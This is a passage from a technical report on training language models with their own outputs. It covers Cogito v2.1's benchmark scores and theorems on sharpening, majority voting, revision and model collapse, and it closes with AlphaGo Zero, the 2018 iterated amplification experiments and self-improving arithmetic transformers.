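| Terminal-Bench Hard | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 15.6% | 15.9% | −0.3 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 46.3% | 39.6% | +6.7 |
| LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 21.7% | 54.7% | −33.0 |

Cogito v2.1 came out almost six months after R1 0528 and scored lower on six of the nine tests. Three of the differences are within a point, and some of the others are also too small to be strong evidence. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 3.3 points is one problem. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and treating them as a random sample of such questions gives a score of 76.8% a standard error of about three points.

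The gap on long-document questions is too large to be due to chance. Cogito's score was well under half of R1's on these questions, which require combining information from texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next 80B, a much smaller model released two months before v2.1, scored 60.3%. Deep Cogito had listed longer queries among v2.1's improvements. The cause may be a preference for short reasoning, too few long texts in the post-training data, or poor handling of long inputs by the service the testers used. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and only the first would be related to the training method.

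On IFBench, which checks whether a response satisfies unusual but exactly verifiable constraints, Cogito led by 6.7 points. Deep Cogito would hope for this kind of result from broad post-training, as opposed to training aimed at mathematics and code. Qwen3 Next again scored higher than both, at 60.7%.

The ranking of Cogito v2.1 and R1 0528 on AIME 2025 depends on who runs the test. Puter quotes 89.47% for Cogito, apparently from Deep Cogito's own charts. DeepSeek reports 87.5% for R1, a figure NVIDIA repeats on its page for the model. Cogito is therefore two points ahead in the developers' results, but it is three points behind in independent tests by Artificial Analysis, which scored Cogito 17 points lower and R1 11.5 points lower than their developers did. DeepSeek allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer and averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, while Deep Cogito averaged over 32.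 On a test this short, differences in prompts, token limits and how final answers are read can easily outweigh any effect of the training method.

Cogito's scores on GPQA Diamond are closer together, at 77.7% in what appears to be the company's own figure and 76.8% from Artificial Analysis. For R1 0528, the developer reported 81.0% and Artificial Analysis measured 81.3%, but Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, measured 76%. Independent testers can therefore differ by five points on identical weights, slightly more than the gap between Cogito and R1 in the table. The table is still the better comparison because a single firm tested both models.

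How much credit the method deserves for these scores depends on facts that neither company has published. If Deep Cogito came this close to R1 0528 with a small fraction of DeepSeek's post-training compute, its recipe is efficient. That is plausible, since its first eight models cost under $3.5 million in total, but there is no matching figure for DeepSeek's post-training of R1 0528. Deep Cogito also started later, after DeepSeek had released both R1 and R1 0528 with their reasoning visible to users. It could have learned from those outputs, directly or by copying design choices, and no benchmark would show whether it did. DeepSeek credited neither RLHF nor a larger teacher with the gains in R1 0528, so the best-controlled comparison available is between IDA and reinforcement learning, not between IDA and the two rivals named in April 2025.

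Outsiders have measured brevity less often than accuracy. According to The Decoder, Deep Cogito's chart shows v2.1 averaging 4,894 tokens per question, the fewest of the models shown, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 9,178, the most. The company chose the tests and the rivals "of similar capabilities" itself, and the average covers all the benchmarks, so a few with very long answers could dominate it.

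All these scores date from 2025, and the leading models have improved a lot since. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now leads GPQA Diamond with 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, compared with 76.8% for Cogito v2.1. Retesting v2.1 has also become harder. Artificial Analysis' *Cogito v2.1 (Reasoning)* shows no score on the current version of the firm's index and notes that the model has no public interface. The weights remain free to download under a permissive licence, so a laboratory with enough hardware could rerun every benchmark in the table, including the long-document test on which the model did badly. Rerunning the training would require data and code that Deep Cogito has not released.

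## Mathematical results on when a model can improve from its own output

Deep Cogito has published too little for outsiders to test its recipe, but theory can still establish what loops of this type can do under stated assumptions. The puzzle is why models trained on their own answers sometimes improve, even though they get no information from outside. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no computation on a signal can add information about its source. If a model has never read the birth year of an obscure composer, for example, a thousand samples from it will not supply the year.

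### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that the gain from self-improvement is computational. A model can contain knowledge that is hard to extract. The number of possible responses to a prompt grows exponentially with their length, and finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method does it efficiently. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, so a model can recognise a good response with less computation than it needs to produce one. Training can then store the result of a long search in the weights.

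A self-reward, r_self(y | x), is any score for response y to prompt x that comes from the model alone. It might be the model's grade for its own answer, or the share of its samples that agree with that answer. Sharpening is training that shifts probability towards the responses with the highest self-reward:

π(x) ≈ argmax r_self(y | x), taken over all responses y

For their theorems, Huang and colleagues use the simplest self-reward, the log-probability that the base model gives the whole response, log π₀(y | x). They study two ways to sharpen. In the fine-tuning version, the trainer draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward, and fits the model to the winners by maximising

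Σ log π(y_best | x)

over the prompts. This is one round of IDA, with best-of-N selection as the amplification step. The reinforcement learning version takes the RLHF objective and puts the self-reward in place of the reward model:

E[r_self(y | x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

With log-probability as the reward, the exact solution is π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β), the old distribution raised to a power. If three responses start with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first response's probability rises to 0.54 with β = 0.5 and to 0.92 with β = 0.1.

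A sharpened model gives the response that the base model already rated highest. The mathematics does not address whether that response is correct, and accuracy improves only if higher-rated responses are more likely to be correct. Huang and colleagues tested this separately and found that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every pairing of model and task they examined. Choosing the most probable of up to 50 samples always beat a single random sample, but it beat greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at each step) only in some pairings. Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse when the model was weak at the task or when the selection favoured short responses that left out the reasoning.

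A model's own probabilities may not identify the best of its answers. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices and had it list 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was within 1% of the correct answer for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate with the highest probability was that close for only 19.2%. Greedy decoding reached 20.2%, so picking the most probable of the 50 candidates gave no improvement.

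### How much coverage the loop needs

Even when the self-reward is a good guide, selection can only pick a response that turns up among the samples. Write y* for the base model's most probable response. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by

C = E[1/π₀(y* | x)]

averaged over prompts, so a high C means poor coverage. If y* has probability 0.05 on every prompt, C is 20. If it has probability 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the rest, C is 501, because the average is dominated by the prompts on which the best response is rare.

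The paper also proves a lower bound for methods that learn about the base model only by sampling responses and computing their probabilities, and that draw the same number of samples for every prompt. In the worst case, the total number of samples such a method needs grows at least in proportion to C/ε², where ε is the share of prompts on which it may fail, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the model class. The fine-tuning version needs about that many samples, so it is worst-case optimal among these methods. The bound does not apply to a variant that draws more samples for harder prompts, which needs a number proportional to 1/ε.

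The guarantee assumes that the student can represent the distribution of best-of-N winners, which is a serious restriction for IDA. Huang and colleagues cite earlier results showing that a network cannot in general replace a long chain of serial reasoning with a direct answer. Their own method avoids this problem because best-of-N generates responses in parallel, and each winning response can keep its written reasoning. The student only has to learn which response to write. The guarantee does not cover Deep Cogito's attempt in v2 to distil reasoning into direct answers.

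Reinforcement learning can work without good coverage, but only if it explores. A simple version that compares pairs of responses from the base model still needs coverage, and also needs y* to be more probable than its nearest rival by some fixed factor. The exploring version adds a bonus for trying responses that are worth investigating given the current model. The number of samples it needs depends on how well rewards for some responses predict rewards for others, not on C. For a linear class of models with d features, Huang and colleagues give cases where fine-tuning needs a number of samples exponential in d and exploration needs only a polynomial number. They describe this example as stylised, since anyone with access to such a model's parameters could sharpen it by rescaling them. Exploration also reduces the number of samples needed to find y* without changing what y* is, so if y*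 is wrong, the model will reach that wrong answer sooner.

### Majority voting over several rounds

Majority voting is a form of sharpening in which the self-reward is the total probability of all responses that end in the same answer. The earlier calculation for five independent samples and two possible answers covers a single vote. If distillation is perfect, so that the next model gives each answer directly as often as the vote would have chosen it, the same calculation applies again in every round. Each round replaces p, the probability that one sample is right, with the probability that at least three of the five are right:

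p′ = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

| Starting accuracy on the question | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |

The loop strengthens the model's existing preference for one answer over others, so its effect on a test score depends on the mix of questions. If the model starts with a 60% chance of answering correctly on 70% of the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, its average score rises from 54% to 57%, then to 63%, and eventually approaches 70%. With the proportions reversed, the score falls from 46% towards 30%. The limit is the score that the original model would have reached with an unlimited number of votes. Further rounds allow the final model to get close to that score with one sample per question, but they cannot raise the limit.

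With more than two possible answers, the limit depends on how often the most common answer is right.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the majority answer. A complete update multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(1/β), and over many updates its probability approaches 1. Actual training steps complete only part of this update, so convergence should be slower in practice. The theorem also assumes that the majority answer never changes during training, so it does not cover cases where the model corrects a wrong majority answer.

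He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 problems, the model became more confident, but whether its answer was correct did not change. Its answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Revising an answer instead of voting on it

Voting counts only the final answers and discards the reasoning. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead shows the model its previous solution and has it solve the problem again, reusing all, some or none of that solution. One test problem starts with a unit stick that has one red end. A piece is repeatedly picked at random and halved, and the model must find the expected length of the red-ended piece after five splits. Among eleven independent answers, the wrong value 1/10 appeared three times and the correct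 63/256 only twice, so the vote failed. With the paper's method, the untrained model reached 63/256 on its eleventh successive attempt, which shows that this kind of amplification can work even when voting fails.

Wu and colleagues describe revision with two rates. A revision corrects a wrong answer with probability f, the fix rate, and spoils a right one with probability b, the break rate. If A(k) is accuracy on attempt k, then

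A(k+1) = A(k) · (1 − b) + (1 − A(k)) · f

Suppose each step corrects a fraction f of the model's wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones. Accuracy then approaches f/(f + b), and each step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − f − b. With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a model that starts at 50% rises to 60%, 66% and 69.6%, approaching 75%. A model that starts at 90% falls to 84% and then 80.4%, because its first step spoils 9% of all answers and corrects only 3%.

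A high fix rate alone is no advantage. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, revising from a full previous solution fixed 3.8% of wrong answers per step and broke 2.0% of right ones, which puts the balance point at 65%. When the researchers substituted a solution to an unrelated problem, the model mostly replaced one guess with another, so the fix rate rose to 14.4%, but the break rate rose to 13.8% and the balance point fell to 50%.

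The rates are only approximately constant. At constant rates of 3.8% and 2.0%, ten revisions should close about 45% of the distance to the balance point, but in the experiment they closed roughly 84%. Most likely, the easy mistakes were fixed first, so the fix rate started high and then fell. The model predicts the end point of revision better than the speed of getting there.

Wu and colleagues then add distillation. In each round, the model learns to answer directly as a teacher would after reading one earlier attempt, and to revise as a teacher would after reading an attempt that is one revision further on. They prove that after n rounds the trained model's k-th attempt has the same distribution as the initial model's attempt number (n + 1)k. In the 75% example, one round raises the accuracy of the direct answer from 50% to 60%, matching the initial model's second attempt, and raises that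 of the second attempt to 69.6%, matching the initial model's fourth. After three rounds, the direct answer reaches 69.6% and the second attempt 74.3%. Distillation makes the first attempt as accurate as a later one and each revision equivalent to several, but the accuracy of both still approaches 75%.

The proof relies on several idealisations:

- The teacher keeps the initial model's weights throughout.
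- The student reproduces the teacher's distribution over whole solutions exactly, question by question. In the actual training, it only moves towards the teacher's token probabilities, and the method caps large differences.
- For the limit to be unique, repeated revision must eventually forget its starting point, so that every first attempt leads to the same long-run mix of solutions.

It also follows that distillation improves the direct answer exactly when revision would have improved the initial model without any training.

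### Whether the loop has an upper bound

Under the assumptions of Wu and colleagues' theorem, the initial model's own revision process sets a limit that no number of IDA rounds can exceed. This rules out unlimited improvement, but Deep Cogito claims only that IDA can carry a model past its overseer.

Replacing the frozen teacher with the newest model in each round, as most versions of IDA do, makes the loop faster but doesn't raise the limit. If each round distils two applications of the current revision step into one, the trained step becomes equivalent to two, then four, then eight of the original steps. Repeating the original step still leads to the same 75%, however many times it is done. To go higher, training has to change f or b in a way that repeating the original step would not.

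Learning across questions can do that. The proof assumes each question has its own parameters, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so a technique practised on one problem may help it fix an error in another. He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems where the answer it rewarded was usually wrong, and it still went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. Wu and colleagues likewise found that training on one mathematics competition raised scores on others. These results show that real networks can exceed the question-by-question limit, but not by how much.

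Shared weights can also lower accuracy. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies majority-vote training on N two-answer questions that share one parameter, for instance a general bias towards a particular answer. Training pushes each question towards its current favourite, but each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the signal. The shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle, while the shared bias grows as fast as before. As long as most questions are undecided (between 21% and 79%, for votes of three), they amplify the bias. If it wins the race, the model gives every question the same answer, and its self-assigned reward approaches the maximum while accuracy falls to chance. The critical number of questions is roughly

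N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

where λ is the strength of the sharing and δ the size of the random bias at the start. F(a) is the push towards the favourite at the model's initial confidence a, and F* is the largest value that push can take. In one simulated setting, collapse set in at about 536 questions. This offers an explanation for a puzzling result of He and colleagues, whose training was stable on 128 problems or fewer and failed consistently on 512 or more.

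Ding's theory also includes an effect that protects against collapse. If becoming more confident about one question also makes the model more confident in its different answers to other questions, collapse requires more questions, and a strong enough effect prevents it however many questions there are. Experiments on a small transformer supported the main mechanism. The model never collapsed when its design removed the shared bias, and adding the bias back restored the collapse. But predictions based on the untrained network matched the outcome in only 71% of cases, and nearly all the errors underestimated the risk of collapse. In one condition, the theory predicted no collapse, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. A developer could use the theory to rank risks but not to certify a run as safe.

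Tools and outside checks raise the limit more reliably, because they bring in information that the model doesn't have. When a compiler runs a program or a proof checker tests a proof, the result doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. He et al. stress that such checks stay reliable as the model's solutions become more sophisticated. In the fix and break model, a check that catches nine out of ten harmful revisions lowers b from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises the limit from 75% to 97%. A check that catches all of them raises the limit to 100% for any question that revision has some chance of fixing.

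So the claim that improvement has no upper bound is false for a closed loop that learns each question separately. For a loop that generalises across questions and has access to outside checks, these theorems neither set a fixed ceiling nor prove that improvement continues.

### The gap between generating and verifying

The amount that a model gains from checking its own work can be measured before any training. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as

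gap(M) = J(M reweighted by its own checks) − J(M)

where J is the average score on a task. This is the first bracket of the equation for one round, with self-checking as the form of amplification. If distillation loses at most ε, the next model gains at least gap(M) − ε.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families by having each model generate 128 responses per question and check each one. With a stable checking method, the relative gap (the gain as a share of the room left for improvement) grew with pretraining compute. With nearly every method, the smallest models had no positive gap, even on problems they could sometimes solve.

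The task mattered as much as the model's size. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model answered 41% correctly, but self-checking added less than one percentage point. If a model hasn't learned a fact, rereading its answer does little to show whether the answer is right. On 4 × 4 sudoku, the same model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and self-checking added 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing on sudoku. Checking a finished grid is in principle far easier than filling one in, but it helps only if the model can do it. These results count against Deep Cogito's suggestion that IDA works in every domain, at least when the model selects answers using only its own judgement.

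Song and colleagues also ran the loop for several rounds on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, at about the same pace for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Meanwhile, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, which means the models were more often right on the first try but had lost some of the rare correct answers that a later round could have selected. Two models also gained more in the first round than their gaps allowed. The extra gain came from learning the answer format the test required, but a developer looking only at the scores could have mistaken it for better reasoning.

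Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned the idea into a pair of equations. Let U_s be the model's average uncertainty about its direct answers, and U_v its uncertainty about the answers it selects after checking. Lower is better for both. The gap drives both down:

dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE

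where E grows with the gap U_s − U_v, and α is larger than β because direct answers improve faster. The gap therefore shrinks exponentially and the process stops at a finite level. If E reaches zero when the gap does, the final uncertainty is (αU_v − βU_s)/(α − β), calculated from the starting values. With U_s = 1.0, U_v = 0.7, α = 2 and β = 1, both end at 0.4.

In this example, the trained model's direct answers end up better than its checked answers were at the start, because checking improves during training. In this limited sense, a model can surpass its original selector. Sun and colleagues assumed these equations and fitted them to training runs rather than deriving them from how networks learn. They also measured capability by the model's uncertainty, which falls just as readily when the model grows confident in a mistake. In an extension where outside data improves the checking step,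 the final capability level depends on how much of that data the trainer uses and hardly at all on when it is used.

### Model collapse and how filtering prevents it

The falling pass@k in Song and colleagues' experiment is a mild form of a problem that can ruin a training loop. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output and the models gradually lose information about the original data. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

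Three kinds of error can degrade a model trained on its own output: a finite sample may miss rare outcomes, a network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Sampling error alone is enough to cause this. Suppose that an outcome has probability 1% and each generation trains on 100 samples. The chance that the samples miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a model that copies its data exactly will then never produce that outcome again. Because lost outcomes never return, the model eventually produces only one outcome. Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for normal distributions, whose variance shrinks to zero when each generation is fitted to a fixed number of samples from the previous one.

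They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters over successive generations of its own text. Its predictions of real text got worse, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. Unlike IDA, this setup put every generated text into the next training set, good or bad, so the theorems describe distillation without amplification.

Feng and colleagues worked out how good a filter has to be. In their model, a generator labels examples with error rate p, and a filter keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. A new classifier then trains on what is left. With unlimited data, it becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

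p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly inaccurate if p is above it. The threshold is the point at which right and wrong labels are equally common among those the filter keeps. If a filter keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, p* is 75%. From 100 labels of which 70 are wrong, it keeps 27 right and 21 wrong, and the classifier learns the right rule. With 80 wrong, it keeps 18 right and 24 wrong, and the classifier learns the opposite rule. An imperfect filter can thus rescue data that is mostly wrong. The all-or-nothing outcome comes from assuming two classes, a simple linear classifier and infinite data, and real tasks show a gradual version of it.

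In the eigenvalue task, a model trained on ten million unfiltered examples, 50 times the size of the generator's own training set, performed worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy. Noisy filters produced accuracies in between, roughly in the order that p* predicted.

Feng and colleagues' test on news summaries showed, more surprisingly, that a stronger model is not always better at selecting from another model's output. A version of Llama 2 generated the summaries, and a version of the newer Llama 3 wrote better ones. Yet training on the summaries that Llama 3 selected gave results similar to random selection, while training on those that Llama 2 selected from its own output produced a model better than the generator. Self-selection worked partly because Llama 2 was choosing among summaries of many more articles than it had originally trained on, so the articles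 added new information. In the eigenvalue task, where self-selection failed, the generator could only choose among answers to the same question.

These results cover a single generation of training, whereas IDA applies the filter in every round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) extends the analysis to repeated retraining with an imperfect filter, in the simpler setting of linear regression. Short-term improvement depends on the number of synthetic examples, the filter's bias and how strictly it selects. A strict filter removes random error but shifts the data towards its own bias. More samples can average out the random error over repeated rounds, but a constant bias shifts the data in the same direction each time.

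## Experiments on games and algorithmic tasks with computable answers

When a program can compute the right answers, researchers can follow a training loop for dozens of rounds and see where errors enter. Board game experiments also use the program's evaluations in training, while most of the arithmetic and maze experiments use them only to score the results.

### AlphaGo Zero

Advocates of IDA most often cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe in *AlphaGo Zero* how the program started from random play and learned only by playing against itself.

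The program's neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability p for every legal move and an estimate v of who will win, in the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The network can play without looking ahead by choosing the move with the highest p.

Amplification comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which explores selected lines of play. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one works its way down the tree of possible continuations, at every step taking the move a with the highest value of

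Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions reached through a so far, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried a, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. At first the second term dominates, so the search follows the network's guesses. As n(a) grows, the evaluations dominate instead. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path with the result.

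The moves' shares of the visits then form a new distribution, π. Suppose the network gives an obvious capture a probability of 0.6 and a quiet move 0.1, but the search finds that the capture loses to a reply three moves later. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go to the quiet move, its probability in π is 0.75.

The network trains on both the search and the result of the game, the two targets that the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also describes. Leaving aside a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

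(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The second term is the cross-entropy from teacher distillation, with the search as the teacher. The first term has no counterpart in a language model that learns only from its own judgement.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days, in which a network with 20 blocks of layers played 4.9 million games against itself. That network then won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The second run trained a 40-block network for 40 days and produced the ratings that advocates usually quote. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, assigns the 4.9 million games to the 40-day run and, at 25,000 games per round, infers 1,960 rounds. The correct result of that division is 196 rounds, and the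 games come from the three-day run.

The 40-day program reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Without search, its network rated 3,055, which Ord places at roughly the level of a human professional. A 400-point Elo lead means about ten wins for every loss, so the network alone would win only about 2% of its games against AlphaGo Lee, which used search. A fairer comparison is with the original AlphaGo's network, which rated about 2,200 without search, according to *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026).

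According to Ord, training stopped at a plateau where the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. At that point, amplification still added 2,130 rating points in each round, but distillation lost all of them. For a developer who wants good answers without extra computation, the relevant rating is the network's rating without search, which was 3,055.

Search also seems to help strong networks about as much as weak ones, so a Go network that improves still has a much better player to imitate. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) measured the effect of search in KataGo, an independent program of the same type. KataGo's rating rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of simulations, with similar curves for networks of different strengths, and 512 simulations per move added about 1,762 points. In Song and colleagues' experiments on language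 models, by contrast, the gain from self-checking fell almost to zero after two or three rounds.

DeepMind also trained a version on human games. It learned faster at first but ended up weaker than the version that learned from its own search. This supports the idea behind Deep Cogito's claim about overseers, but only for Go, where the rules determine the winner.

Outside researchers have reproduced the result, which they cannot do with Deep Cogito's recipe. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists several open reimplementations that reached superhuman play, including ELF OpenGo, which took two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) found KataGo about 50 times as efficient as ELF by a rough count of self-play computation. DeepMind extended the loop to chess and the Japanese game shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General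 Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaGo Zero had let only the strongest player so far generate new games, a safeguard that the 2017 version dropped by always using the latest weights.

### What the rules of Go supply

The rules of Go determine the winner of a finished game with certainty and almost no computation. Training uses this result as z, so even a network that plays at random receives correct information about which positions lead to wins. The search also uses the rules to determine exactly which position follows each move. The program can produce as many games as the hardware allows, all with correct results.

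The rules of Go determine each game's result, z, which corrects wrong predictions of the winner. Self-play training in Go therefore has an outside check, and the limits on closed loops do not apply to it. Essays and medical advice have no equivalent of z. A language model can predict how a patient would respond to its advice, but no rule corrects a wrong prediction.

Even when every game is scored without error, a program gets feedback only on the games it plays. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found strategies that defeat programs stronger than any human. A plausible reason is that self-play seldom reached the positions those strategies create, so training did little to correct the programs' play in them.

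Anthony and colleagues' expert iteration used the same kind of verdict and achieved strong play in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried to show that a similar loop can work without z. They gave a model, X, a large set of facts and asked it questions whose answers each depended on many of those facts. H, which fills the role the proposal reserves for a person, could look up single facts and send subquestions to X.

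| Task | Question at full size | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after up to 63 applications of a reordering of 64 elements? | Halve the number of applications | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable, given 64 definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Evaluate y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-bit strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0, then 1, in the first gap and add the results | 10,000 |
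| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that | 20,000 |

Four processes ran in parallel:

1. H answered sampled questions with X's help, and the system recorded each subquestion and final answer that H chose.
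2. A second model, H′, learned to predict those choices.
3. H′ took H's place and, with X's help, answered a much larger number of questions.
4. X trained on the resulting questions and answers.

H′ needs far fewer examples than a model that learns the whole task, because it only has to learn how to split a question and combine the answers.

Permutation powering shows how H combines X's answers to solve a larger problem. Suppose σ permutes eight elements in the cycle 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 5 → 8 → 3 → 6 → 1, and the question is where 1 ends up after 13 applications. Since 13 = 6 + 6 + 1, H first asks X where six applications take 1, and X returns 3. H then asks where six applications take 3, and X returns 5. Finally, H looks up where σ sends 5, which gives the answer, 8.

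The training pair contains the original question and the answer 8, but neither subquestion. X therefore has to learn to get from the question to the answer directly, and its method need not involve halving. X could answer the questions about six applications because it had been trained on earlier pairs, which were built from questions about three. Each pair uses only one level of splitting, because X's weights already store what it learned from the earlier levels.

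Errors can accumulate from level to level, since H needs several correct answers from X to produce one. If X correctly answers 98% of questions about six applications and its errors are independent, H correctly answers 96% of questions about 13. The experiments showed a slight loss of this kind at each level. To keep training stable, the copy of X that answered subquestions used a running average of recent weights. The researchers also began with problems of size 8 and increased the size whenever X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

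For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a model by ordinary supervised learning on the true answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks and was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning. It used about twice as much computation per question, because each training answer took three to ten calls to both X and H′. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification made 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H. OpenAI described the aim as matching supervised learning with less information.

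The hand-written program that stood in for the person split similar questions the same way each time, which makes it easier for H′ to imitate than a person would be. The way to split each task was also already known, and the chosen range of questions already included the subquestions H would need, whereas a designer working on a real problem would have to arrange both.

The experiments also did not compare iterated amplification with RLHF or teacher distillation. They compared it with supervised learning on true answers, an upper benchmark that no developer could use on the tasks the method is meant for. Iterated amplification came close to this benchmark, which shows that it can perform nearly as well without an answer key, given a sound way to split questions. The researchers could have simulated RLHF with a program that picks the correct answer from each pair, but this would have supplied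 the answer key that the experiment was designed to do without.

### Longer sums and larger mazes

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, removed most of the amplification step. A model that has learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits can often add 17-digit numbers too. The researchers had a model with 14 million parameters label slightly harder problems with its ordinary answers, trained it on those labels and all earlier data, then repeated the process with harder problems. A typical round added 50,000 examples.

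| Task | Range of the labelled data | Range reached | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits in reverse order | 1–16 digits | 100 digits, nearly perfect | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1–10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
| Ordinary addition | 1–10 digits | 70 digits, over 98% correct | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits, nearly perfect | Length and vote |
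| Shortest path in a 30-point maze | Up to 9 steps | 30 steps | Vote |

Reversed addition is easier than ordinary addition because the model writes the last digit first, so it can work out each carry before writing the digit that depends on it. The model failed on the harder tasks without a filter, and its accuracy on ordinary addition began to collapse within ten rounds.

Neither filter checks answers against the correct ones. A model working beyond its range tends to leave out digits or steps, so the length filter discards answers much shorter than the longest in the batch. For the vote in multiplication, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On 5-by-6-digit products, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. If the models had erred independently, at least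 four would have agreed on the right product for only 3 or 4% of the problems. A vote this strict can discard many correct answers, but that matters little when a program can generate unlimited new multiplication problems.

In the mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checked each path against the map. This is encouraging for loops without outside checks, but the voters were separately trained models, which are less likely to share a mistake than several samples from one model.

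Lee and colleagues call the usual failure an "error avalanche". Wrong labels at one length make the model less accurate at the next, where it produces more wrong labels. To find out how much error the loop could tolerate, they inserted false answers into the data for reversed addition. Performance collapsed once the errors passed a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Realistic mistakes, such as dropped or off-by-one digits, did more damage than random numbers. The model also memorized its mistakes, and its accuracy on problems it had mislabelled fell as training went on.

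When a model scored below 98% on 11-digit sums, training it on more of its own answers to those sums lowered its accuracy on both 11- and 12-digit sums.

The researchers also tried raising the difficulty faster, by including in each round every length on which the model already scored over 99%. The range of lengths the model could solve then grew roughly exponentially, and multiplication reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. This version did need an answer key, because the researchers chose the lengths by test accuracy. Pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters extended their range faster than the small model.

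A program wrote all the problems in these experiments, and the researchers could raise the difficulty by one digit or one step at a time. Both conditions are hard to meet with ordinary language. The loop failed on multiplication when the model had to give the product without written steps, because the model could not solve even slightly longer problems that way. Deep Cogito's attempt to distil reasoning into direct answers faces a similar difficulty.

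Lee and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Zhang and Parkes (2023) that is closer to IDA. In each round, the model solved addition problems with a written chain of thought, then learned to give the answers without it. It progressed from adding 6-digit numbers to adding 24-digit numbers.

### Putting answers together from parts

Recent work has examined which kinds of error stop such loops. *Compositional Self-Improvement*, whose label accuracies appeared earlier, separates mistakes in the parts from mistakes in combining them. Let ε be the chance that at least one part is wrong, ξ the chance that the combined answer is wrong even when every part is right, and ρ the chance that the model's direct answer is wrong. Combined answers make better training labels than direct ones whenever

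ε + ξ < ρ

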